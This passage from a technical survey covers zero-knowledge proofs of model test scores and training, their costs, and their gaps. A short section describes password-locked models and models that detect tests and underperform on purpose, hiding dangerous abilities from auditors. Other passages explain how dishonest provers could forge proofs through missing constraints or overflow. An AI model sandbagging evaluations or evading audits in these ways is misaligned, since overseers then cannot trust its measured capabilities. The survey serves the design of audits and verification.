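1. The developer exports the model to a standard format. The toolkit turns it into a circuit and produces a large proving key and a small verification key.
2. The developer runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
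3. For each pair, it produces a proof that contains a hash of the weights.
4. It publishes the proofs together. Anyone can check them, confirm that the hash is the same throughout and calculate the score.

If a developer publishes all the outputs, a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model, but outsiders can also examine questions the developer didn't ask, such as whether a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does worse on some groups of people. A developer that wants to keep the outputs private can add another proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. Even then, the proofs disclose the general type of network.

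These are some of the costs that South and colleagues measured, for one forward pass on ordinary processors without a GPU:

| Model | Weights | Proving time | Checking time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
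| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The language model has a quarter of the image generator's weights but took 20 times as long to prove, because proving time depends on the number of operations. It also needs a proof for every token it generates. A 100-token answer would take 77 hours on one machine, although the developer could generate the answer first and then prove all the tokens in parallel. The proving key has to fit in memory, and South and colleagues found that its size was the main limit. Newer systems are faster for language models.

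Because proving is slow, South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove". The provider answers a user at once and supplies the proof later, or only if the user asks. Users could challenge random or suspicious answers and receive a reward when the provider fails the challenge. If a challenge costs 10 dollars and one in 20 exposes a swapped model, a reward of 200 dollars would cover the user's costs on average.

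A proof made after the answer is given shows that the committed model could have produced the answer, but another model may have actually produced it. This matters most when few answers are possible. If a cheaper model agrees with the committed one on 95 per cent of inputs, each random challenge has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, and users need about 60 challenges for a 95 per cent chance. Long answers are harder to match by accident, but they also require the provider to fix the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. Allen and colleagues note that a public seed can supply these numbers.

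The system also relies on a trusted setup, in which many people contribute secret random numbers to the public parameters. The setup is secure as long as at least one of them deletes their secret. A more important weakness, which South and colleagues acknowledge, is that the developer knows the test before committing to a model, so it can train a model to do well on exactly those questions and then produce a valid proof of the score.

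### Committing before the test is chosen

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, deal with this weakness by changing the order of events. In their protocol, the trainer has to fix the model before the auditor chooses the test:

1. The auditor decides how to calculate the score and which range of scores is acceptable. The trainer turns the model's architecture and this rule into a public circuit.
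2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on them and commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. The two parties go through the layers from last to first, using sumcheck for matrix products and lookups for non-linear functions.
6. The auditor checks the remaining claims against the commitments and the test texts, recomputes the lookup tables itself, and accepts if the score lies in the agreed range.

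The auditor has to recompute the tables because a trainer who could choose them could also choose the functions that the network computes.

The standard score is the model's loss on the auditor's texts. This is the sum of −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. With small changes to the last part of the circuit, the same proof can cover the difference in loss between two groups of texts, as a test of fairness, or the loss on a single passage, where a low value suggests that the model memorised it.

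Liang and colleagues prove that a false score passes only if the trainer breaks one of the building blocks, and they put the total probability of this at about 1 in 2^127. They cite experiments in which extra training on biomedical papers lowered the average loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99, far more than the rounding in their arithmetic could account for. An auditor could use this to check a claim that a model specialises in biomedicine, but would first need other models' scores for comparison.

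The "PoT" in the name stands for proof of training, but the protocol doesn't prove training, because it covers only the forward pass and not the backward pass, which computes the gradients. A trainer could download someone else's model, commit to it and receive a valid certificate, because the proof doesn't cover where the weights came from. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they certify an outcome "attributed to" training, but their table misleadingly compares their times with those of systems that prove something different, the training steps themselves.

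### What the 131 seconds cover

For a test text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report these costs on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020:

| Model | Commitment to weights | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

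They put the proving time for a model with 13 billion weights at 131 seconds, about a twentieth of what South and colleagues needed for one token from a model with 250,000 weights.

Nobody timed a complete proof for the 13-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on artificial numbers in tables of the right size, then added up the times, weighted by how often each model uses each operation. For the non-linear functions, they interpolated between measured sizes. The totals cover only these operations. The GPU had no other work during the measurements. When other users shared it, the same computation sometimes took 70 times as long.

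The 131 seconds also exclude the time needed to commit to the weights. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, committing to this model's weights would take about half an hour, but the trainer needs to do it only once. As with the earlier systems, the proof covers a copy of the model with rounded weights.

Proving time grows more slowly than model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of weights grows 104-fold and the proving time grows 8-fold. Proving the multiplications by weight matrices takes only 4 to 6 seconds in the models with just over a billion weights. Softmax accounts for 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time, and the time it takes depends mainly on the length of the text.

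### The cost of a whole test

A real test has many questions. Suppose that an auditor sends 1,000 short ones, each of which fits into 512 tokens together with its answer:

1,000 × 131 s = 131,000 s, or about 36 hours

That is on one GPU. The questions are independent, so 36 GPUs could finish in about an hour. If checking a proof takes half a second, the auditor can check them all in a little over eight minutes.

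The parties could save most of this work by sampling. The trainer commits to the weights, receives the questions and publishes all 1,000 answers. The auditor then picks 50 at random for the trainer to prove. If a tenth of the answers didn't come from the committed model, the chance of all 50 passing would be about 0.5 per cent. The proofs would take less than two hours on one GPU. A trainer who replaced only five answers would usually escape detection, but this could change the score by no more than half a percentage point.

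Long answers are far more expensive. Models that reason at length or use tools can produce 100,000 tokens for a single task, which is 195 times as long as the texts in the measurements. Attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the length, about 38,000-fold. Suppose that attention, including softmax, takes 70 per cent of the 131 seconds, roughly its share in the smaller models:

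attention: 92 s × 38,000 = 3.5 million s, or about 40 days

everything else: 39 s × 195 = 7,600 s, or about 2 hours

One answer would therefore take one GPU nearly six weeks, but the computation wouldn't fit in its memory. For a single attention head in a single layer, the table of attention scores for 100,000 tokens has 10 billion entries, which take up 320 GB at 32 bytes each. The A100 in these experiments has 40 GB. A prover could split the table into pieces, but nobody has measured the overhead of doing so at such lengths.

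The model's answer also has to be graded. This adds almost no work for a multiple-choice question, but if the answer is a computer program, the auditor has to run it. South and colleagues note that this is simple when the developer publishes the program, and much harder when the developer wants to keep it secret and prove only that it works.

### Circuits with missing constraints

The probability of 1 in 2^127 applies only if the circuit describes the model correctly. If a programmer leaves out a constraint, a dishonest prover can produce a valid proof of a false result without breaking any cryptography.

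In the fixed-point example, the circuit checked that 33,060 = 129 · 256 + 36 and that the remainder was between 0 and 255. Without the range check, the prover could choose 1,000 as the quotient and −222,940 as the remainder. The equation would still hold, so the circuit would accept 3.9 as the product of 0.3 and 1.7. By repeating this throughout the network, the prover might be able to produce almost any score. The verifier wouldn't detect this because it sees only the finished proof. Xue and colleagues point out that attackers have used missing constraints in other zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions.

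Every constraint slows the proof, so developers have a reason to remove them. Many are redundant because toolkits build circuits from ready-made parts, and each part checks its own inputs even if an earlier part has already done so. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that removes a constraint only if the remaining ones still guarantee what it enforced. On circuits from the toolkits ezkl and zkml with up to 25 million constraints, the program removed a quarter of the constraints on average and shortened the proving time by a third.

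Removing checks by hand is risky because two checks may each be redundant only while the other is there. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10, with x and y both between 0 and 10. If x is in this range, y must be too, so the check on y is unnecessary. The check on x is unnecessary for the same reason. But if both are deleted, the circuit accepts x = 1,000 and y = −990.

In zkLLMPoT, the trainer compiles the circuit, so the auditor has to examine it or compile it independently. A tool that safely removes constraints guarantees that the shorter circuit rejects everything the original rejected. It does not add constraints that the original lacked, so it helps only if the original circuit was correct.

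### What a proven score leaves open

Even a flawless proof shows only that specific weights got a specific score on specific inputs. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate does not guarantee a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use.

The developer chooses which weights to commit to. In the Llama 4 case, the tested version did better than the public one. A developer facing a rule that restricts highly capable models would want the tested version to do worse, and could commit to an early checkpoint while using the finished model. If the developer serves the finished model to the public, users can expose the swap by demanding proof that the committed model produced their answers. This check doesn't work if the model is used only internally, because outsiders have no answers to challenge.

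A developer can also report only its best result. Suppose that it submits 20 checkpoints, each of which would answer 90 per cent of the auditor's questions correctly in the long run, and the auditor tests each one on a fresh set of 100 questions. The best score will probably be around 95 per cent by luck alone. The auditor can prevent this selective reporting by publishing every result.

A proof of a test result is only as useful as the test, as South and colleagues write, and some tests don't measure what people take them to measure. Committing to the model first prevents the trainer from fitting it to the exact questions, but the trainer knows in advance how the auditor will calculate the score, and can often guess the subject and train on similar questions. The trainer also sees the questions during the audit, so each set works only once. Revealing them is a particular problem if they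 are sensitive, as in a test of knowledge about weapons. South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet and let developers refer to it by its hash, but the party running the model still has to see the questions.

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance. They may rewrite the instructions, give the model tools, let it try several times or train it a little further on the task. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A valid proof that the model failed one attempt with a poor prompt therefore doesn't show that it can't solve the problem.

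A developer could train the model to give wrong answers on a dangerous subject unless the prompt contains a secret password. The developer doesn't need to know the auditor's questions to do this, so committing to the model before seeing them doesn't prevent it. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use might also underperform on tests even if its developer didn't train it to. In both cases the proof is valid, because the committed weights do produce the wrong answers.

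A proven high score on new questions is therefore much stronger evidence than a proven low one. A high score shows that the model can answer such questions, but a capable model would also score low if the testers made little effort or if the model concealed its ability. States that require a test for dangerous abilities before deployment, as in Baker and colleagues' example, would have to rely on low scores. They would need testers who try many prompts, tools and rounds of extra training on the committed weights. Proving every attempt cryptographically would take far too long, so such testing is more likely to take place on a computer that both sides trust or inside a trusted execution environment.

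## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and their cost (2023–2026)

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) shows that committed weights result from running a stated training algorithm on committed data. A certificate for a test score doesn't show where the weights came from. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and set out the guarantees such a proof should give.

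### The statement

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) give a compact definition in *ZKBoost*, a paper on decision trees, and its form fits any training algorithm. The verifier holds two commitments, C_M to the model and C_D to the dataset. The prover shows that it knows a model M, a dataset D and two secret random numbers, r and ρ, such that:

- C_M = Com(M; r)
- C_D = Com(D; ρ)
- M = Train(D)

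Com is the commitment function. Train is public and includes the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. It usually also takes a seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so only one M is correct.

The last line has no tolerance, so the spoofs that defeated proof-of-learning don't work. With a sound zkPoT, nobody can prove a false statement without breaking the cryptography, so it also no longer matters how much a cheat will spend. Sun, Bai and colleagues point out this advantage over proof-of-learning in *zkDL* (2023).

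If the developer chooses the seed, it can train many times and prove only the run it likes best. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the seed after the developer has committed to the data.

### What training adds to a forward pass

Proofs of evaluation cover a forward pass, in which each layer multiplies its input A by its weights W. Training needs two more products per layer. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to whatever its subscript names, and ᵀ for a matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

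- forward: Z = A · W
- error passed back to the previous layer: G_A = G_Z · Wᵀ
- gradient for the weights: G_W = Aᵀ · G_Z

The non-linear functions also have backward versions, which need their own constraints.

The optimiser then changes the weights, which in plain gradient descent takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages per weight and divides one by the square root of the other. A proof has to carry both averages from step to step, and neither division nor square roots are easy to express in a circuit.

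The weights also change at every training step. To prove a test score, a developer commits to the model's weights once, which takes about half an hour for 13 billion weights at the rate Liang and colleagues measured. A training proof that commits to the weights after every step would repeat this work each time, so one GPU would need about 57 years for the commitments alone in a run of a million steps.

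Tan, Gascón and colleagues observe that existing protocols prove the entire training process, so the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of steps, and they look for a way to avoid this. For a simple model with one best set of weights, a prover could in principle skip the steps and show only that the gradient is almost zero at the final weights. In a deep network, a small gradient shows only that the weights fit the data, which may be just as true of stolen weights.

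### A model with a thousand weights

Garg and colleagues built their system for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. They used it to prove training on a 4 GB dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each.

Their protocol combines succinct proofs with MPC-in-the-head. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute on data that none of them can see in full. Here the prover plays all the parties. To hide the number 7 among three parties, it might give them the shares 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7. The parties can add hidden numbers separately, but have to exchange messages to multiply them. The prover commits to a record of what each party received and sent, and the verifier then chooses two of the three records to open. Two shares don't reveal the number, but a false calculation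 leaves a contradiction in the records. If the verifier has a two-thirds chance of opening the records that expose it, a cheating prover goes undetected through 40 repetitions with a probability of about 10^−19.

This approach needs little memory but produces large proofs, so Garg and colleagues added succinct proofs to balance memory use against proof size. The prover spent about an hour processing the data, which it can do before it has a model, and less than ten minutes on the part that depends on the model. The verifier took less than half a minute on that part. Liang and colleagues give the proof size as 350 MB, about 9 per cent of the dataset.

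### zkDL

Sun and colleagues moved from a thousand weights to ten million. They start with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the backward pass, ReLU lets the error through where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. For each input Z, the prover supplies two helper values, the absolute value Z′ and a sign bit S, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then describe both directions:

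- Z = Z′ · (2S − 1)
- A = Z′ · S
- G_Z = G_A · S

Suppose that Z = −3 and an error of 7 arrives from the next layer. Then Z′ = 3, S = 0, and both A and G_Z are zero. A cheat might claim that G_Z is 7. The verifier draws a random number r and checks all three equations at once:

[Z − Z′ · (2S − 1)] + r · [A − Z′ · S] + r² · [G_Z − G_A · S] = 0

With r = 10, the honest values give 0 and the false one gives 700. The proof must also show that S is 0 or 1 and that Z′ is in the permitted range.

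A conventional sumcheck proof has to go through the network one layer at a time. In zkDL, the prover commits to the helper values at every ReLU, which also splits the computation into short pieces that don't depend on one another. The prover can therefore stack pieces of the same shape from different layers and training steps and prove them together. Stacking 1,024 steps adds only ten rounds of sumcheck.

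The test network had 10.5 million weights and eight hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 images. Both the prover and verifier used an A100 GPU. All figures are averages per training step.

| Steps proved together | Proving | Checking | Commitments and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, layer by layer | 49 s | 46 s | 835 kB |
| 1 | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 282 kB |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 62 kB |
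| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB |

For a run of 78,000 steps, the length that Jia and colleagues used for proof-of-learning, proving would take about 19 hours and checking about four. The commitments would take up 680 MB. These figures are modest, but they grow with the length of the run, so checking a very long run would still take a lot of work. Stacking also requires the prover to keep all the intermediate values. For 1,024 steps of this small network, the weights alone take up 43 GB. For the same number of steps of the 405-billion-weight model in the section on proof-of-learning, they would take up 830 TB at 2 bytes each.

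The security theorems cover networks in which ReLU is the only non-linear function, and the worked example uses a squared-error loss. Training a language model also requires softmax and normalisation, in both the forward and backward passes.

### One proof for the whole run

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) wanted a proof that stays short however long the training lasts. Their system, Kaizen, which they describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, relies on recursive composition, in which each proof includes a check of the one before:

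1. The prover makes a proof π₁ that one training step leads from the weights in commitment C₀ to those in C₁.
2. The circuit for the second proof contains a training step from C₁ to C₂ and also the program that verifies π₁. A valid π₂ therefore shows that the second step was correct and that the prover had a valid proof of the first.
3. The prover continues in this way, with each new circuit containing one training step and one check.
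4. The verifier receives only the last proof, and by accepting it accepts the whole chain.

Kaizen uses recursion to give the verifier a single 1.63 MB proof for a million training steps, which takes 130 milliseconds to check. Separate proofs of that size for each step would total 1.63 TB and take 36 hours to check. The developer has a valid proof after every step, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

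The method is worthwhile only if checking a proof takes far fewer constraints than a training step. Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed a way to compose sumcheck-based proofs and merge claims about committed tables, so that the circuit doesn't have to check each claim separately. They report that this is 24 times as fast as generic recursive proofs. Proving one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, took 15 minutes with a batch of 16 images.

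Kaizen takes about a thousand times as long to prove a training step as zkDL does for a network of the same size. Part of the difference arises because Kaizen's network, VGG-11, applies each weight at many positions in an image. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, the usual size for a VGG-11 this small, a forward pass takes about 153 million multiplications per image, compared with 10.5 million in zkDL's network. Kaizen's batch is smaller, however, so its step involves only about four times as many multiplications in total. The remaining factor of more than 250 comes from recursion, hardware and implementation, which the published figures don't separate.

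A chain of proofs also has to be built in order. Abbaszadeh and colleagues later evaluated a tree instead, in which the prover merges proofs in pairs. With 1,024 steps, the prover can prove all the steps in parallel and then merge the proofs in ten rounds.

Recursion can also make a proof harder to trust. Because the verifier's random questions come from a hash, the next circuit has to recompute that hash. Common hash functions take many constraints, so recursive systems often use special ones built from simple arithmetic, which cryptographers have studied for less time. Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues (2026) list avoiding such hash functions as an advantage of their scheme, *Falafel*.

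### Later questions about the data

Regulators and copyright holders usually want to know about the training data rather than whether gradient descent was carried out correctly. ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues presented in 2024, covers both. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Outsiders can later send audit questions, and the developer returns each answer with a proof that it was computed correctly from the committed data or weights.

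This helps with a problem from the first section, where changing one comma in a document was enough to defeat a proof of exclusion. An audit can test for resemblance instead of an exact match. For example, a photographer could request the number of images in the committed dataset that differ from theirs by less than some threshold. The training proof is needed to show that the model was trained on that dataset. But each such query needs a proof that covers the whole dataset, and someone has to choose a measure of resemblance that works.

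For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, Liang and colleagues list a proving time of 328 seconds per training step, a checking time of 6 milliseconds and a proof size of 9 kB. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe ZkAudit as an audit by re-execution, which doesn't fit their table or the account by Allen and colleagues.

### Fine-tuning, trees and shared training

One way to reduce the computation a proof requires is to prove only fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a comparatively short time. Fine-tuning often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA might train two thin matrices with 8 × 4,096 entries each, so each step changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

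VeriLoRA, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, proves LoRA fine-tuning steps, reportedly for language models with up to 13 billion weights. LoRA saves less proving work than the small number of trained weights suggests, because the data and the errors still have to pass through the frozen matrices. Of the three large matrix products per layer, only the one that computes the gradient for the frozen weights can be skipped. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets targets of less than 250 kB for the proof of one step and less than 3 MB for an epoch. A proof of fine-tuning does not cover the original model's training, which used most of the computation and data.

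Melissaris and colleagues prove that an XGBoost model was trained correctly. XGBoost, which banks often use to detect fraud, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The proof starts from the finished trees, because repeating the training inside a proof would be slow. The prover would have to sort hidden records at each branch without revealing where they went. Instead, the proof sends every record through the finished trees, reconstructs the totals at each branch from the bottom up, and checks that each split was the best available. It can check different trees in parallel. On random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, the method was three to six times as fast as an earlier system.

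Bontekoe and colleagues apply zero-knowledge proofs to federated training, in which several parties train on their own data and a central server combines their updates. Their proofs cover both the local steps and the server's work. For LeNet, a small digit classifier, one round took about 150 seconds to prove, and the proof was 70 kB.

### Gaps in the proofs themselves

Training gives a dishonest prover more places to exploit a missing constraint. Melissaris and colleagues warn about overflow, which can occur because proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime, so large numbers wrap around. With a prime of 101, numbers up to 50 might stand for themselves and 51 to 100 for −50 to −1. Then 30 + 30 gives 60, which stands for −41. A prover who can force an overflow at the right point can make a false result satisfy the equations. Checking the range of intermediate values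 prevents this but makes the proof longer. Sun and colleagues saw no overflow in their experiments, but honest runs don't show what a dishonest prover could achieve by looking for one.

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, found a simpler gap in a proof for linear regression. The gradient depends on the error, which is the prediction minus the label, but the verifier did not check that the errors matched the committed labels. A prover could therefore have committed to true labels while training on false ones. For example, if the model predicted 0.8 and the committed label was 1, the error should have been −0.2, but the prover could have entered 0.8, as if the label were 0. Sharma added the missing check.

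### What a large run would cost

The table compares the published measurements. Confidential-DPproof (2024) proves that training added enough random noise to protect individual records. Its prover and verifier must exchange messages throughout, so it produces no proof that others can check.

| System | Model | Weights | Proving | Checking | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | about 1,000 | 10 min, after 1 h of preparation | 30 s | 350 MB |
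| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 h | 100 h | – |
| zkDL | Fully connected | 10.5 million | 0.86 s per step | 0.19 s per step | 8.7 kB per step |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 0.006 s per step | 9 kB per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10 million | 15 min per step | 0.13 s in total | 1.63 MB in total |

Large language models may train for about a million steps. At Kaizen's speed:

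1,000,000 × 15 min = 250,000 h, or about 28 years

That is for a network with 10 million weights. A developer that has saved its checkpoints can shorten the delay by proving many steps at once, and a thousand machines would finish in about ten days, not counting the time to merge the proofs. The total amount of work is a bigger obstacle, and it is harder to avoid because it also grows with the model.

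The overhead estimates here compare the proving time with the time an A100 would take to do the same arithmetic at 40 per cent of its rated speed, or 125 trillion operations a second. A zkDL step involves about 4 billion operations, which would take 32 microseconds, while its proof takes 0.86 seconds. The next table gives the same calculation for Kaizen and for the 13-billion-weight forward pass from Liang and colleagues. The last column applies the result to a training run that cost 100 million dollars.

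| Basis of the estimate | Proving time ÷ computing time | Cost of proving the run |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, forward pass only | 1,200 | $120 billion |
| zkDL | 27,000 | $2.7 trillion |
| Kaizen | 7.7 million | $770 trillion |

An overhead of 500,000, roughly midway between those of zkDL and Kaizen in orders of magnitude, would bring the cost to $50 trillion, about two-fifths of annual world economic output.

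These figures assume that an hour of proving costs as much as an hour of training and that the overhead doesn't change with model size. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic. The work of computing a matrix product grows much faster than the number of entries, while the work of proving it grows more nearly in proportion to that number, so large models should have a lower proving overhead. In zkDL, quadrupling the batch from 16 to 64 images raised the proving time only from 0.85 to 0.86 seconds. Small networks also leave most of a GPU idle, so training them takes longer than the calculation assumes. The lowest figure, however, leaves out the backward pass, the optimiser and the commitments to the weights. The range covers nearly four orders of magnitude, and even its lower end is far more than a developer would pay.

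Proving a random 1 per cent of the steps would cut the proving work by a factor of a hundred, but the verifier would lose the guarantee that every step was correct. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to verify international agreements on AI, none of which is a cryptographic proof of the training computation. The six are security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and intelligence work.

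### The wrong arithmetic

Developers train models in floating-point arithmetic, but the proofs cover fixed-point arithmetic, so even a proof that took a practical amount of compute would cover a different computation from the one developers run today.

Using fixed-point instead of floating-point arithmetic introduces a small error in a test score, which the developer can measure. In training, such errors can grow from step to step, so a developer that trained in floating point can't repeat the run in fixed point and expect the same weights. It has to train in fixed point from the start and release that model.

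Rounding can erase small weight updates. Sun and colleagues used a scale of 2^16, so the smallest possible change to a number is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 0.01, a weight's update should be 0.000001. This rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change however often the same gradient recurs. A finer scale for the weights solves this but requires larger numbers and more range checks.

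The loss of quality can be small. Fixed-point XGBoost came within one percentage point of the standard version's accuracy on three datasets. No comparable result exists for a large language model trained entirely in a proof system's arithmetic. The chips that developers buy are also fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit formats that such systems don't use.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) changes the proof rather than the training. Its version of sumcheck proves that a sum is approximately equal to the claimed value. The prover and verifier both use approximate arithmetic, and the verifier accepts two numbers that differ by up to δ, whereas the ordinary verifier requires them to be equal.

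The tolerance lets a cheat shrink an error until the verifier accepts it. In the sumcheck example from the previous section, the true sum was 63 and the honest prover sent the curve g(x) = 17 + 23x + 6x². Suppose that a cheat claims 64 and sends 17.5 + 23x + 6x². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 64, so the first check passes. The false curve is 0.5 too high at any random point the verifier picks, so the error has halved. The ordinary protocol rejects any error that remains at the end. Here, twelve rounds of halving reduce the error to 1/4,096, and the verifier accepts if δ is larger than that. Other curves can shrink the error faster if the cheat is lucky with the random points.

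Bitan and colleagues limit how far this can go. Let v be the number of rounds, d the degree of the curves, |S| the number of points from which the verifier chooses and Δ the error in the original claim. A false claim passes with a probability of at most about:

v·d/|S| + 2^v · ((v + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c)

Here c is about 2d for complex numbers and 3d for real ones. For twelve rounds and curves of degree 2, with complex numbers and a very large S, the bound falls below one half only when Δ is more than about 6 × 10^16 times δ. To detect an error of 0.001 even half the time, the parties would need a tolerance of about 10^−20. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers have about 16 significant decimal digits, so the proof would need more precise arithmetic than the training it covers. The bound may be loose for typical cheating, but the researchers describe a dishonest strategy that makes progress round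 by round and comes close to the bound for a single round.

Their main application is a proof about products of number lists that several parties hold in pieces, and they left complete circuits for later. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extend the method to circuits with many layers of additions and multiplications. These are harder because the verifier multiplies approximate values at each layer and the errors could build up. They set the tolerances from the input layer backwards, so that a large error in the output stays above the limit at every later check. They prove that an honest claim within Δ₀ of the exact result always passes, and that a claim further than Δ from it passes only with a small probability. The precision their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also construct a zero-knowledge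 version.

Both papers are theoretical, and neither gives proving times for a neural network. Das and colleagues cover only circuits of additions and multiplications, so ReLU, softmax and the square roots in AdamW would need further work. The guarantee also concerns distance from the exact mathematical result, and an honest developer's long floating-point run may end far from that result. A verifier would probably have to apply the method to short stretches of the run and allow some error in each. A developer could then push the weights slightly in a chosen direction in every stretch. Proof-of-learning had the same weakness, but its tolerance was much larger and less well understood.

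### Data that match their commitment

A perfect training proof takes the committed data as given. Sharma illustrates this with a bank that suspects a financial company of training a model on stolen customer records. The company can commit to a dataset that includes the stolen records, train on it honestly and produce a valid proof, because the statement M = Train(D) does not limit what D contains.

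Sharma's protocol adds the bank as a third party. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records. The trainer then proves the training and whether each record it used is in the bank's set. An auditor learns which records match without seeing any of them. In tests on credit-card data with up to 23 features per customer, proving each training step took up to 3 seconds, and each membership check added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kB. For a billion records, the membership proofs would total 20 TB.

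The trainer commits to its data twice, once by columns for the training proof and once by rows for the comparison with the bank's records. Sharma acknowledges that the protocol does not force the two commitments to contain the same data, so a thief could commit to harmless rows while training on stolen columns. The comparison also detects only exact matches, so rounding every customer's income to the nearest hundred would probably hide the theft.

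The proof does not cover anything that happened before the commitment. A developer could have a language model paraphrase a collection of forbidden books, commit to the paraphrases and train on them exactly as stated. If the proof starts from committed weights instead of a random seed, it also does not cover the data used to produce those weights. Bontekoe and colleagues use a trusted auditor to confirm that each party's data are authentic. In practice, before the developer commits, someone has to inspect the data or the organisation that supplied them has to sign them.

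## Exact replay of sampled training steps (2024–2026)

The most damaging spoofs of proof-of-learning exploited the verifier's tolerance for reproduction error. A verifier that can repeat a training step and get exactly the same bits as the prover doesn't need a tolerance. Invented checkpoints 0.98 apart, with data that hardly move the weights, fail at the first check because the replay ends close to the earlier checkpoint instead of exactly on the later one. Jia and colleagues had to reject hashed checkpoints, but bit-exact replay lets the verifier compare two 32-byte hashes instead of two sets of billions of weights.

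Exact replay doesn't stop a thief who finds a genuine training path to the stolen weights, if one exists that takes little compute. But a developer who wants to swap a batch in its log now needs a substitute that produces exactly the same update, and nobody knows an efficient way to build one from realistic data.

### Making different chips agree

Software settings can make training repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across different types. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how to get identical weights on different types. Their method is meant for a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects the company of adding data or stopping early. The client asks an auditor, who may own a different type of GPU, to repeat the whole run.

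When two chips add the same numbers in different orders, their results usually differ only in the last digits. The trainer and the auditor therefore compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. For example, if they computed to six decimal places and rounded to three, 0.123412 on one chip and 0.123415 on the other would both become 0.123.

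Rounding fails when the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 0.123499 and the auditor 0.123501, one rounds to 0.123 and the other to 0.124, and the runs diverge. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too, getting 0.123.

Copying every rounding direction would create new errors. For example, the trainer might get 0.123001 and round down to 0.123, while the auditor gets 0.122999. The auditor would normally round up to 0.123, but if it copied "down" it would get 0.122. The trainer avoids this by logging a direction only when its result is further than a set threshold from the rounded value, and otherwise logging "ignore". Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte.

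Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The trainer and auditor ended with identical weights every time. Neither ordinary training nor rounding without the log achieved this.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Training on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, 1 epoch |
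| Compressed log, one step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Compressed log, whole run | about 7.5 TB | about 43 GB |
| One step, ordinary | 24 s | 8 s |
| One step, trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| One step, auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The paper describes ordinary training in this comparison only as having no rounding and no disk access. The ratios may therefore not include the slowdown from 64-bit arithmetic, which the paper lists separately as a limitation.

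For ResNet-50, the log of one training step is about as large as the model's weights. The auditor needed only about 25 of the 456 million entries per step, but the trainer can't predict which ones.

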